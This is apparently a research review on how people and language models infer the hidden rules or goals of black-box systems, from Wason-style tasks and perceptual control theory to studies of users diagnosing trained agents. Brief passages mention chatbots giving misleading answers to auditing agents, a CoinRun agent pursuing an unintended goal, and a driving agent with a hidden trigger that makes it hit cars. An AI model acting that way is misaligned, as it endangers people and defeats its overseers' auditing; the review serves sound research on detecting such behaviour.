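Some programs could not have corrected this mistake. "Forward 1, RPT 1" sends the tank forward twice under nearly every guess that the students made. A more useful program has at least three different instructions and a number after RPT that is greater than one but less than the program's length. With "forward 1, fire 1, turn right 15, RPT 2", the tank fires and turns once more, which fits the true rule and none of the other seven common guesses. Separating eight candidates takes at least three yes-or-no tests, but the tank's movements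 give more information than a yes or no.

Dunbar and Klahr explain the students' behaviour as a search through possible hypotheses and possible experiments. A hypothesis has a frame with slots, which for RPT are what the number does, what kind of unit the tank repeats, where that unit begins and ends, and how many times the tank repeats it. The tester fills in the slots from memory or earlier results, chooses a program, predicts what the tank will do and compares that with what happens. The tester then accepts the hypothesis, tests it further or rejects it. Changing any other slot is a small step, but changing what the number does means giving up the frame, which the students found hard.

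Seven students, whom the researchers called Theorists, found the new frame by thinking about the results they already had. The other 13, the Experimenters, ran about six programs each without stating any hypothesis, and found the frame by seeing what one of the useful programs did. Tests can therefore suggest a purpose the tester had not considered, when an output is surprising, as well as rule out purposes the tester already had in mind.

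In a second study, ten students had to list ways that RPT might work before trying it. Five listed the true rule. All ten then discovered it, in 6.2 minutes on average and with about six experiments each. The studies show that people can often think of the right answer if someone presses them for alternatives. They don't establish how much time a list saves, because the groups were small and the second had already spent time thinking.

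The third study gave the task to 22 children aged 8 to 11 who had each had 45 hours of programming lessons. Two discovered the rule, but 14 said they were certain they had, so 12 were certain and wrong. The children and the adults both used 17% of their experiments on the most useful kind of program, but the children drew different conclusions from the results. They kept the idea that the number counted repetitions and adjusted it to fit the latest result, proposing for instance that RPT repeated the program N − 1 times or N/2 times. When reminded of results that didn't fit, they said that the tank usually worked the way they had described.

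Many of these children had seen the evidence they needed, so better tests alone would not have helped them. They needed to think about the number differently. *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) later added two searches to the model, one for ways of representing the data and one for kinds of experiment.

### Controlling a system without being able to describe it

People who tested BigTrak had to explain the device. In Berry and Broadbent's (1984) *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, people instead had to control simulated systems, and afterwards they answered a written questionnaire about them. Practice significantly improved their control but had no effect on how well they answered the questions.

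The best-known of these systems is a sugar factory. The player sets the number of workers each turn and tries to keep output at 9,000 tons. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give its equation:

Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁,

where W is the workforce in hundreds and P is the output in thousands of tons. Both stay between 1 and 12, and on about two-thirds of turns the program also moves the output up or down by one. The subtraction makes the factory confusing. With output at 6,000 tons, 700 workers produce 8,000. If the player keeps the same 700 workers, output falls back to 6,000 on the next turn.

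In the original experiments, people who controlled the factory better were significantly worse at answering the questions. Some psychologists concluded that people have two ways of learning, one of which they cannot put into words, and that the two interfere with each other. Buchner and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. Someone who gets output to 9,000 tons and keeps 900 workers will, apart from random changes, see 9,000 tons turn after turn. That person controls the factory very well but learns almost nothing about what 900 workers would produce when output is at 6,000 tons, which is the sort of question people were asked. On this account, poor controllers answer better because they see more combinations of workforce and output.

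They tested this on 38 students at the University of Bonn, who each controlled the factory for two blocks of 30 turns. The students got output on target (8,000 to 10,000 tons) for about eight turns in the first block and nine in the second. They saw about 20 different transitions per block, while the factory has 144 combinations of output and workforce. On average, they answered five of the 12 questions correctly. Across the paper's two experiments, better controllers saw fewer transitions, and people who had seen more transitions answered more questions correctly, but both patterns held only under certain conditions.

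This matters for anyone who judges testers by asking them to state a system's purpose. A tester may know how to get what they want from a system without being able to say what it does, so a poor verbal answer doesn't prove they learned nothing. Skilful use doesn't prove understanding either, since a user who has found one set of requests that works has little reason to try others. Asking testers both to state a purpose and to predict how the system would respond to untried inputs would reveal more than either alone. Testers would also need time to explore before anyone judged them on results. The sugar factory has no purpose in the sense meant here, because the target of 9,000 tons was the player's.

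### Finding out what a game wants done

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 abstract computer games that come without instructions. Players learn which actions are available and must work out the rules and the goal by trying them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on 458 members of the public in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt at each game they saw. The 90-minute sessions paid about $130, plus $5 for every game completed.

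ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, calls the games 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people completed each one. It revised or dropped games that were too hard. But its figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest of these games completed it, while only two of the 14 who tried one of the hardest did.

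Many of those who failed had clearly worked out a good deal. In the game that two of 14 people completed, the ten best players all finished at least six of the nine levels. In another, three of ten players finished no levels. The scores don't distinguish people who never found the goal from people who found it but couldn't reach it. Players also didn't have to state the goal, so ARC-AGI-3 has the same weakness as the sugar factory as evidence about whether people can name a system's purpose.

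AI systems are now very good at these games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up, at a cost of $26,000. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reported that it also scored 99.9% in a different set-up. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that by December the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% in the second set-up, and that the winner of a separate competition for open-source systems had scored 72.56%.

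These percentages measure how many actions a player needs on each level relative to the median human player, so they are not comparable with the 42% for people. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the median player. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard set-up carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the other preserves its reasoning and condenses long sessions so that it can build on earlier work. The same model did far better when it could keep more of its reasoning about earlier tests.

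### Language models as testers

In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) directly studied what a tester gains from running its own tests. They had GPT-4o, an older model, work out three kinds of black box: short programs that turn a list of numbers into one number, rules for which strings of symbols are allowed, and an equation from economics that ranks baskets of goods. For the first two, GPT-4o described the hidden rule in words and another model scored the description out of ten. For the equation, the researchers measured how far GPT-4o's estimates were from the true values.

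GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten randomly chosen examples, even when it received 100. A statistical program that weighed every candidate rule against the same examples kept improving. GPT-4o also kept improving when it started with ten random examples and then chose up to 50 queries of its own, and it did better this way than with random examples alone on all three kinds of box.

GPT-4o's queries might simply have produced better data. To check, Geng and colleagues used a yoked control, in which the tester receives the record of somebody else's session and cannot influence the outputs. A second copy of GPT-4o read the queries and answers that the first had collected, and it did worse than the first on all three kinds of box. The statistical program did not consistently benefit from the chosen queries either. The queries seem to have been useful mainly to the model that chose them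 to check its current idea, and the researchers point to similar findings in people. However, the second copy also lacked the analysis that the first had written between queries, so some of the gain may have come from writing down ideas rather than from choosing inputs.

The researchers also examined 20 poor answers for each kind of box, all from the version without queries. For the number programs, 17 of the 20 were needlessly complicated. For the equation, 16 of the 20 neglected the data. Choosing queries reduced both kinds of error, though how much depended on the complexity of the box.

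*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on a broader set of 96 black boxes, including circuits, ciphers and simulated physical systems. The models had 10 or 20 turns to explore and then had to predict outputs for new inputs. The best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged over 70% on most of the easy boxes and about 40% on most of the hard ones. The researchers blamed poor planning, because the models did not adapt their exploration well to what they had already seen. The later ARC-AGI-3 scores show that newer models can explore unfamiliar games very efficiently. AI agents also investigate other chatbots for hidden behaviour, and those chatbots may give misleading answers.

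### From rules to goals

A hidden rule is easier to test than a goal in one respect. In Wason's task, the experimenter's answers were always correct, so a single contrary answer disproved a guess. An agent, however, can fail to reach its goal, so the tester has to assume something about the agent's competence, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. Testing the number rule or BigTrak requires no such assumption.

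The hidden rules also stayed the same throughout each session. A student who doubted a result could repeat the test. The children who said that the tank "usually" worked their way were wrong, because the key always did the same thing. If a system learns during testing, "usually" might be accurate.

Of these tasks, one group of Yin and colleagues' black boxes comes closest to hiding a purpose. In this group, the model plays a two-player game against an opponent whose strategy is hidden. Some of these opponents vary their play according to a set strategy. The model is scored on how well it plays, so it never has to say what the opponent is trying to do.

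## Finding a goal by disturbing what a system controls

A person adjusting a shower has an aim, unlike Wason's number rule or the BigTrak key, and *Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017) uses this as an example of purposeful behaviour. As other people in the building draw hot water, the bather turns the tap back and forth to keep the water comfortable. Someone who watched only the tap would see no obvious point to the turns. A thermometer in the water would show what they were for, because its reading would barely change.

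The American control theorist William Powers built a general theory on cases like this in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. His perceptual control theory holds that living things act to keep what they perceive at a value they set themselves, which he called the reference. The quantity they keep near the reference is the controlled variable, and a disturbance is a push that would change it if nothing resisted. In this work, a system's purpose is the goal it actually pursues. Experimenters usually know that goal because they gave it to the participant as an instruction.

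Marken (2008), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, a set of slides, reduces the theory to two equations:

o = G(r − p)

p = o + d

Here p is the perceived quantity, r its reference value, o the system's output and d the disturbance. The gain G measures how strongly the system reacts to an error. Both equations hold at once, because the output alters the perception while the perception alters the output. Solving them gives

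p = (Gr + d) / (1 + G).

If r is 0 and the gain G is 30, only 1/31 of the disturbance gets through, so a push that would have moved something 10 cm moves it about 3 mm. *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) reports experiments with practised people in which the estimated gain was typically at least 30.

In the simplest of these experiments, a person used a handle to keep a bar of light level with a row of dots while a computer pushed the bar up and down at random. The person could see the bar but not the pushes. In absolute value, the handle's correlation with the pushes was normally above 0.99, and its correlation with the bar was normally below 0.1. A tester who looked for whatever best predicted the handle would have picked the pushes and dismissed the bar, even though the bar was what the person was trying to control.

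Powers then changed how far the handle moved the bar at different positions. People's hand movements changed to match, and most did not notice the change. A table of inputs and outputs like Ashby's would therefore have described the apparatus more than the person.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a tester needs the kind of assumption that control theory provides. The assumption is that a system's goal is to maintain whatever its actions protect from disturbance.

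### The test for the controlled variable

William James had suggested looking for purpose in how a creature gets round an obstacle, and Powers turned that idea into a measurement. Marken (2014), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, a book with the same title as the slides, gives the steps:

1. Guess which quantity the system is controlling, preferably one that can be measured.
2. Predict how far a disturbance would move that quantity if nothing resisted.
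3. Apply the disturbance.
4. Measure how far the quantity really moves.
5. If it moves about as far as predicted, drop the guess and make another. If it hardly moves, try other disturbances, and accept the guess only if they have little effect too.

Runkel (2003) explains in *Do it yourself* how two people can try this with a pair of rubber bands. They knot the bands together and each hook a finger through one end. One person, the controller, keeps the knot over a mark on the table. The other, the tester, slowly moves their end around. If the controller's finger stayed still, the knot would move half as far as the tester's finger, so the tester can make the prediction in step 2 without the controller's help.

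Suppose the tester's finger moves back and forth with a standard deviation of 4 cm. With no resistance, the knot's position would have a standard deviation of 2 cm, or a variance of 4 cm². But the tester measures a standard deviation of only 0.1 cm for the knot, or a variance of 0.01 cm². This is 1/400 of the expected variance, so something is cancelling nearly all of the disturbance. By the equation above, the gain is about 19, since (1 + 19)² = 400.

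Powers summarised such comparisons in a stability factor, which is zero when the observed variance matches the expected variance and negative when the system's actions make the quantity steadier. In his experiments, the factor typically ranged from −4 to −9 for a bar that someone was controlling. For other bars, it was between −1 and +1 in short runs and close to zero in ten-minute runs.

Runkel points out that the test rules guesses out more reliably than it confirms them. If the knot moves exactly as far as the physics predicts, nobody is controlling it, but if it stays put, there may be a simpler explanation, such as a nail through the knot. Powers therefore added a check that the system can sense the quantity. The tester blocks the controller's view of the knot with a piece of cardboard. The knot then starts to wander if the controller has been watching it, whereas a nailed knot stays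 where it is.

A variation in BluWiki's *Perceptual control theory/Demonstrations* tests whether the controller is keeping the knot in place or simply mirroring the tester's hand. The tester ties a string to their own rubber band, keeps their usual hand still and pulls the string with the other. The controller still moves to keep the knot in place, even though the tester's usual hand hasn't moved.

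### Choosing a disturbance that separates two guesses

Two guesses about what a system controls can predict almost the same resistance to a small disturbance. In an example from Marken's slides, a computer changes the width of a rectangle and a person adjusts its height to keep its size constant, where "size" might mean area or perimeter. If the rectangle starts as a 4 cm square and the width grows to 4.2 cm, the person will reduce the height to 3.81 cm to keep the area constant or 3.80 cm to keep the perimeter constant, a difference too small to measure reliably. If the width grows to 6 cm, the two heights are 2.67 cm and 2 cm. A tester who makes only small changes could therefore collect a lot of data without learning which quantity the person controls.

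There may also be more candidates than the tester expects. Powers showed people four bars side by side, each with its own random disturbance, and one handle that moved all four, two of them in the opposite direction to the others. He asked people to hold something about the display constant. They could hold a single bar still, keep two bars level with each other, or keep three in a straight line, and Powers counted at least 16 possibilities. Most people were baffled at first when he asked for something other than a single bar, and some needed broad hints. If a person was keeping two bars level, a tester who considered only single bars would have rejected all four and might have concluded that the person had no purpose.

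Researchers have used the test on behaviour that nobody had instructed. One proposal was that baseball fielders catch a fly ball by running so that its path stays straight in their field of view. In 2004 Shaffer and colleagues tested this on dogs chasing Frisbees, which fly far more irregularly. According to Marken, the paths that the dogs saw were not straight, which rules the proposal out. The researchers instead suggested that the dogs were keeping the path straight in segments. This resembles how the children with BigTrak adjusted a failing idea to fit the latest result, although a revised guess may be right. Researchers can find out by testing it with new disturbances, alongside rivals such as the idea that pursuers control how fast the target moves across their view.

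### The coin game

Powers also devised a game in which one person finds another's purpose by moving coins. In Runkel's version, the controller lays out four coins in a pattern and writes down a description of it. The tester then moves one or more coins. The controller must correct any move that spoils the pattern, and says "no error" if the move doesn't spoil it. The tester continues until they feel sure they can make three moves that the controller will correct and three that the controller won't. If they can, the two compare descriptions.

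Suppose the controller has laid a dime, a penny, a nickel and a quarter in a row from smallest to largest, and the tester thinks the purpose is to keep them in a straight line. The tester pushes the nickel slightly out of line, and the controller says "no error", so the straight line doesn't matter. The tester then swaps the dime and the quarter, and the controller swaps them back because the order does matter.

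Requiring three moves of each kind keeps the tester from making the mistake Wason's students made, because the tester has to try moves that should break the pattern as well as moves that should preserve it. More than one answer may still fit the results. If the four coins in size order are also in date order, "by size" and "by date" predict the same response to every move. The tester would need different coins to tell them apart, much as Amin and Singh's experimenter has to build a new maze.

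The two players may also describe the same pattern differently. Runkel imagines a tester who passes all six trials and says "Z", while the controller insists it was an "N". The tester can predict every correction, so it is hard to say they have misunderstood. In other cases the tester is plainly wrong. Runkel says testers quite often feel sure of a geometric pattern when the controller was ordering the coins by date, or alphabetically by name.

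The coin game has most of what a direct experiment on this question would need. The tester chooses every input and has to name the purpose, and the controller's note shows whether the answer is right. But the controller is a person with a fixed goal, not a trained system that is still learning. Runkel also presents the game as a lesson and gives no figures for how often testers succeed.

### Marken's "mind reading" program

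In *The Test for the Controlled Variable*, the American psychologist Richard Marken describes a program he wrote that reverses the usual roles, making a computer the tester and a person the black box. Three cartoon characters move around a screen, and the user silently picks one and steers it with the mouse past a stream of doughnuts. The mouse moves all three characters, but the computer adds a different disturbance to each. The program has to work out which character the user is steering on purpose.

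The program does this by calculating how closely each character's movements follow the disturbance to that character. If the mouse movement is m and the first character's disturbance is d₁, the character's position is m + d₁. To move it along an intended path t, the user has to make m equal to t − d₁, which cancels out the disturbance. A second character, with disturbance d₂, ends up at t − d₁ + d₂, which still includes its own disturbance. If the path and the disturbances are independent and vary equally, the correlation is 0 for the character that the user is steering and about 0.58 for each of the others. The program uses the latest 200 values and gives its answer when one correlation is lower than the other two by a set amount.

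Real users don't cancel the disturbance perfectly, and Marken says the program works best once they have practised. One person who tried an online version reported informally that it failed all three times. Another replied that this version seemed poorly tuned, that it could take 10 or 20 seconds to respond, and that the user has to steer well. Three attempts by one person are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that the comparison can fail outside a laboratory.

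Marken also tested whether people could do the same job by watching. Six observers each watched him steer a character on 20 trials and tried to say which character he was steering before the program did. Four did no better than chance, which was one in three, and two were right about 65% of the time. The contest was unequal because the program knew the exact disturbance to each character and the observers did not, and because Marken discarded any trial on which the program answered first.

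### What people see when they only watch

Willett and colleagues tested far more observers with a 32-second film of the rubber-band game. The two players held pens in the loops at either end of the band, and each pen left a trail on a whiteboard. The player on the left had been told to keep the knot over a dot. Viewers had to state that player's instruction in their own words.

| Group | Viewers | Correct answers |
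|---|---|---|
| Study 1, at university open days | 102 | 0 |
| Study 2, online, after a description that mentioned the knot | 203 | 26 (13%) |
| Study 3, asked to watch the knot | 40 | 5 |
| Study 3, asked to watch the left-hand pen | 39 | 4 |

Many viewers thought the player was drawing something, such as a horse, a map of Crete or two kangaroos boxing. Others said the player was copying the person on the right or doing the opposite. "Doing the opposite" predicts where the pen will go almost perfectly, because the player has to mirror each push to keep the knot still, but it wasn't the instruction. Psychologists have known since Heider and Simmel's 1944 experiments with animated shapes that people see purposes where there are none, but these viewers misidentified a purpose that did exist.

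Much of the difficulty seems to have been thinking of the right answer, as with the BigTrak key. When the researchers suggested it and showed the film again, 75% of viewers in the first study and 68% in the second rated it as likely.

Looking at the knot did not noticeably help, but the third study is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. People in the knot group still divided their attention. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the time they spent watching the knot at 4.8 on average and the time they spent watching the pen at 4.3. The pen group rated their time watching the knot at 1.0. With about 40 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

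To check that the drawing was a by-product, Willett and colleagues built a computer model whose only goal was to keep the knot in place. They gave it the right-hand player's movements and adjusted its settings to fit the film. The model's pen traced nearly the same figure as the real player's, accounting for 97% of the variation in the real pen's position. The model had no picture to draw and no information about the other pen except through the knot.

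A follow-up, *Observers fail to detect that behavior is the control of perception* (Mansell, Curtis and Zink, 2019), replaced the film with live observation, using 164 people in pairs. One of each pair used a mouse to keep a dot inside a circle while a computer pushed the dot along an inverted version of the word "hello". To cancel these pushes, the person had to move the mouse so that it wrote "hello" the right way up, and the screen displayed the trace. Most observers concluded that the instruction had been to write the word. The people holding the mouse said they had been keeping the dot in the circle and didn't know they had written anything.

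None of these observers applied a disturbance. The film did show disturbances, because the right-hand player kept pulling on the band, and an alert viewer could have noticed that the knot barely moved. But viewers couldn't hide the knot or pull on the band themselves. The studies therefore measure how well people infer a purpose from observation, and the poor results don't count against the test.

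### When people apply the disturbances themselves

No known study has measured how often people who use the test themselves find a hidden purpose. Marken has put two demonstrations online that would suit such a study. In *Detection of Intention* (2012), three cars appear to follow a red one, but only one is following it and the others happen to be on the same route. The user swerves the red car with the mouse and looks for the car that swerves too. Marken says the follower should be very easy to find this way, especially with slow, smooth movements.

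*Imitation Game*, a prototype on the same website, is harder. Ten squares move around the screen, and the user disturbs them all with the mouse to find the one that resists. According to the accompanying notes, this is difficult at first even with the test, but people should improve with practice. In both demonstrations, people choose from a few visible candidates, so they can find the object that has a purpose without having to think of what that purpose might be.

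The missing experiment would need little equipment. In a version of the rubber-band game described in Closed Loop, a periodical on control theory, the guesser holds one end of the band, moves it freely and tries to explain the other person's movements. Comparing people who did this with people who watched a recording of the same session would show how much intervening helps. The opaque system would still be a person with one simple goal.

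### Where the test breaks down

The comparison in the test is easiest when a system strongly controls one quantity at a constant value. Runkel describes a variation in which the controller moves the knot slowly around the mark in a circle with a radius of one inch. The position of a knot moving steadily round that circle has a standard deviation of about 1.8 cm in any one direction, close to the 2 cm that the disturbances alone would have produced in the earlier example. A tester comparing only these figures would conclude that nobody was controlling the knot, even if it never left the circle. Marken's program works better with a moving goal because it tests for the disturbance's effect rather than for stillness. However, it would give a wrong result if the user's intended path happened to follow one of the disturbances.

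Weak control is harder to detect. With a gain of 1, half of every disturbance gets through, and the variance falls only to a quarter of its expected value. Control is also harder to detect when disturbances are fast. People can't hold the knot still if the tester moves faster than they can react, and Powers kept his disturbances slow, with few changes faster than one cycle every five seconds. Marken notes in *The Study of Living Control Systems* that a control system with a higher gain has to respond more slowly to work properly. A tester who pushes quickly and looks for an immediate reaction may therefore miss a system that would have cancelled the disturbance completely if given more time.

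A system with several goals can appear to behave perversely. Marken's slides model a shopper who controls both calories and savings. Suppose the shopper needs ten portions of food and has $12 to spend, with bread at $1 a portion and meat at $2. Eight portions of bread and two of meat use up the money exactly. If bread rises to $1.20, the shopper can't afford ten portions if any of them are meat, and so buys ten portions of bread. A tester who looked only at bread would find that the shopper buys more of it when it costs more. The total amount of food and the total bill stay constant, and the tester has to think of both to identify the shopper's goals.

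Some purposes don't involve keeping a quantity constant. Powers's analysis of a rat that presses a lever for food suggests how to tell them from purposes that do. Suppose the rat gets one pellet for every ten presses and wants six pellets a minute, so it presses 60 times a minute. If the experimenter adds two free pellets a minute, the rat needs only four more and should slow to 40 presses a minute. With six free pellets a minute, it should stop. Powers says this agrees with what experimenters had observed. A rat that wanted as much food as possible might keep pressing however many free pellets it got.

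An agent trained by reinforcement learning may be more like that rat. It may oppose changes that lower its reward and accept those that raise it. A tester who pushed in only one direction could mistake this for control. The test can still rule out a goal for such an agent. Moving the coin in CoinRun changed the agent's distance from it, and the agent generally did nothing to reduce that distance.

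## How well people infer the goals of trained agents

Researchers who build an agent know its reward function, so they can score a tester's answer against it. These studies treat that reward function as the agent's purpose, though the agent may pursue a different goal, as the CoinRun agent did. Unlike the rubber-band games, the studies use trained systems. In most of them, however, the tester doesn't choose the situations, and many ask for a prediction rather than a purpose.

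### When an algorithm picks the examples

In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) wanted passengers to be able to anticipate what a self-driving car would do. Their simulated car shared a three-lane highway with one other vehicle. Its reward function weighed five things: closeness to the other vehicle, acceleration, changes of speed, turning and distance from its destination. The car always drove optimally for that function, so the goal it pursued was the same as the objective it was given. An algorithm searched 21,216 traffic situations for the ones that would teach people most about how the car traded these five things off.

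The choice of examples depended on how the algorithm expected people to learn. A perfect reasoner would discard every reward function for which the observed drive was not the best possible one, and a single example was then enough to leave only the right function. People can't judge drives that finely. In the model that worked best, a person keeps a candidate reward function θ as long as

d(ξ_θ, ξ) ≤ τ,

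where ξ is the drive the person saw, ξ_θ is the drive that θ would have produced, d is the average distance between the two over time, and τ is how much difference the person overlooks.

After watching the examples, people saw six new situations and, for each, picked which of four possible drives best matched the car's style. They rated their confidence from 1 to 7, gaining that many points for a correct answer and losing that many for a wrong one. Across the paper's experiments, 242 people passed the attention check.

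Seeing a wider range of examples helped people, but seeing more examples did not. People who had seen the car merge in front of another vehicle, but never behind one, tended to think it always merged in front. They did worse on cases where it merged behind than people who had seen no merging at all. The best set of examples was chosen using the model above and included at least one example of each driving strategy. Its advantage over a random set was barely statistically significant, before any correction for the number of comparisons.

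In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022), 216 people watched demonstrations of a robot in three grid games, then predicted its whole best path in six unseen environments per game. An algorithm chose the five to seven demonstrations for each game. The researchers told participants which features affected the reward but not by how much. They also replaced objects such as mud with abstract shapes so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about those objects.

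A path counted as correct only if it was optimal for the robot's reward function. People got 86% of the easy tests right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. The researchers had graded the tests beforehand, rating a test as easier if they estimated that more of the reward functions a person might still believe in would produce the correct path.

Demonstrations chosen to contradict what people would probably expect raised their scores on hard tests from 37% to 44%, but lowered them on easy tests from 90% to 83%. Researchers still use prediction to teach people about robots; *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), for example, compares it with practice based on self-explanation and on erroneous examples.

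### Predicting a move and naming a goal

One of Lee and colleagues' games shows how someone can predict well without knowing the reward. In this game, a delivery robot's penalty for crossing a patch of mud equals its penalty for three moves. The robot takes a detour that adds two moves to avoid a patch, but goes straight through if the detour would add four. Someone who has seen both demonstrations can conclude only that the penalty for mud is between that of two moves and that of four.

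If this person settles on a penalty of 2.5 per patch, they will predict correctly whenever the robot has to choose between one patch and a detour of two or four moves. But suppose there are three patches in a row and the way round takes eight extra moves. The robot's penalty for crossing the mud would be nine, so it goes round. The person puts the penalty at 7.5 and expects it to go straight through. No number of tests with a single patch would have revealed this mistake.

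Towers and colleagues produced more direct evidence that predicting an agent's moves and identifying its goal are different skills. One of their explanations described the Ms. Pac-Man agent's next move, so people didn't have to predict it, yet they picked the right goal only 28.7% of the time, little better than guessing. An agent that moves left may be after a dot or getting away from a ghost. People who saw a video of how the agent had continued from a similar situation during its training did better, picking the right goal 53.0% of the time.

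People's confidence was a poor indicator of whether they were right. With the next-move description, people rated 48 of their answers "very confident", and 20.8% of those were correct. With the video, 60.3% of the "very confident" answers were correct. People also seemed reluctant to believe that an agent had a perverse goal. Losing a life quickly was the right answer to 100 of the 400 questions with the next-move description, but people chose it 86 times and chose survival 144 times. Towers and colleagues suspect a bias towards sensible goals but say that this needs more research.

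An earlier experiment asked people what an agent valued, but not to identify its whole reward function. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained three Pac-Man agents. One earned the game's normal points, which are highest for eating blue ghosts. Another earned points only for power pills, and the third earned a small reward for every step it survived. For each agent, people saw five still images that an algorithm had picked as important, with the agent's move in each. From a list of six objects, they then chose up to two that they thought mattered most to the agent's strategy. They scored a point if they chose the right object and no wrong one, though they weren't penalized for also choosing Pac-Man.

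The 30 people who saw only the images and moves scored 0.8 out of 3 on average. Guessing at random among all possible answers of one or two objects would score about 0.29. Another 23 people, who could also gradually change each image into one meant to make the agent move differently, scored 1.65. If a pill-eating agent takes a longer route when a ghost is nearby, but takes the shortest route in an image without the ghost, the ghost was probably the reason for the detour. A further 28 people, who saw altered images made by an older method, scored 1.18.

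These images are like the results of tests that a program has run for the tester, but they were often wrong. When Huber and colleagues gave such images to the three agents, only 46% to 59% of the images produced the intended move. In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) noted a further problem, that two images can look alike even if the agent would need many moves to get from one situation to the other. Their method looks for situations that the agent can easily reach, and people in their user study understood and predicted agents better with it than with Huber and colleagues' method.

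Knowing what an agent valued did not help people choose between agents. Huber and colleagues also asked people which agent they would choose to play for them if they wanted points, and which if they wanted to survive. The altered images made no significant difference to these choices. An agent that hunts blue ghosts can score more in a shorter game, though people often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more. To choose well, people had to know how the game works as well as what the agent valued.

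### Understanding a reward function

Some of these failures could simply be because people don't understand what a reward function is. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested this with 30 people, most of whom had never taken an AI course. Fifteen read objectives and, for each one, picked which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. Each objective was either a goal, which listed facts the robot should make true, or a reward function, which was a table of points for taking an action while some fact held. People picked the right video for 42 of 45 goals (93%) and 41 of 45 reward functions (91%).

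The other 15 worked in the opposite direction. They watched a robot do something, such as move a suitcase, and wrote an objective that would lead to that behaviour. Only 18% of their goals and 47% of their reward functions were correct. The most common mistake with goals was to include a fact that was true for only part of the video, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot had put it down by the end.

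The researchers then showed five new people videos that marked when each fact stopped being true. This time they got 73% of the goals and 67% of the reward functions right, so much of the difficulty may have come from keeping track of what had changed.

In these simple tasks, people understood reward functions well but had trouble inferring them from behaviour. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because picking one of three videos is easier than composing an objective. The marking was also more lenient for reward functions than for goals, since any table of points that led to the observed behaviour counted as correct, even if it differed from the one the researchers had in mind.

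### Letting people choose what to see

The system in *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people ask to see specific behavior, such as a car merging behind another vehicle. Huang and colleagues' passengers could not make such requests. ASQ-IT's users fill in menus to specify how a clip should begin and end, and what should change or stay the same in between. The system then finds matching clips in a library of recordings of the agent. Its version for a simulated highway allows 30,000 different queries.

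The system turns each query into a formula of temporal logic, which describes how facts change over time. A request for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, and stays behind a car until it reaches lane 4, becomes

(lane 1 ∧ behind) ∧ X(behind U lane 4),

where ∧ means "and", X means "from the next moment" and U means "until". In a first study, 40 people recruited online matched queries to clips and to written descriptions. They chose from four options and were right about 90% of the time on four of the six questions. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring what was supposed to happen in the middle of a clip.

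The second study comes closest to measuring what people gain by choosing their own tests. It was published in 2025, but the first version of the paper, *ASQ-IT* (2023), already reported two user studies and a benefit in finding an agent's faults. Thirteen graduate students, all with some training in AI, investigated a car with a hidden fault. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car below it on the screen. A second policy then took over and tried to hit other cars.

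The researchers told the students about the crashes and showed them two clips. The students proposed causes and then investigated. Eight used ASQ-IT. The other five watched up to 40 clips, which the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm had chosen as important and varied, and could only move forwards or back through them. An exact answer scored 3, a partly correct one 1 and an unrelated one 0. Before investigating, students could also score 2 by including the exact cause among several guesses.

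| Group | Scores before investigating | Final scores |
|---|---|---|
| Own queries (8 students) | 1, 1, 2, 0, 1, 0, 0, 3 (average 1.0) | 3, 1, 3, 1, 1, 0, 3, 3 (average 1.9) |
| Supplied clips (5 students) | 3, 2, 2, 1, 2 (average 2.0) | 1, 1, 3, 1, 1 (average 1.4) |

Four of the eight students who posed queries found the exact cause, compared with one of the five who watched supplied clips. This is weak evidence that queries lead to more correct answers, because if the two systems were equally good, at least four of the five successes would still fall in the query group by chance about 32% of the time. The groups also differed from early on, since four of the five students with supplied clips had already thought of the right cause after two clips.

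The record of how students reached their answers is more informative. One student who posed queries suspected that the car lost control either when it was above another car in lane 2 or when it was above another car in any lane. The student asked for clips of the first situation and saw the car lose control, then asked about the car being above another car in other lanes, and about it being in lane 2, whether or not it was above a car. These queries could have shown that a simpler explanation was enough. Wason's students rarely tried this sort of contrasting test. Another student first thought, mistakenly, that the car was trying to catch up with faster traffic, but found the exact cause after nine queries and 72 clips.

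Three of the five students who were given clips identified the right cause but later replaced it with a vaguer one. They complained that they couldn't get the clips they needed to check their ideas. One said that even 100 videos wouldn't help, because "I need to refute".

It isn't clear whether the students benefited from choosing clips or from seeing better ones. A yoked control, in which another group sees the same clips in the same order, could separate the two, as Geng and colleagues did with language models. The researchers had also told the students what the car tried to do once the fault was set off, and the students were looking for what set it off. No known study has made this comparison for the task of finding an agent's reward function.

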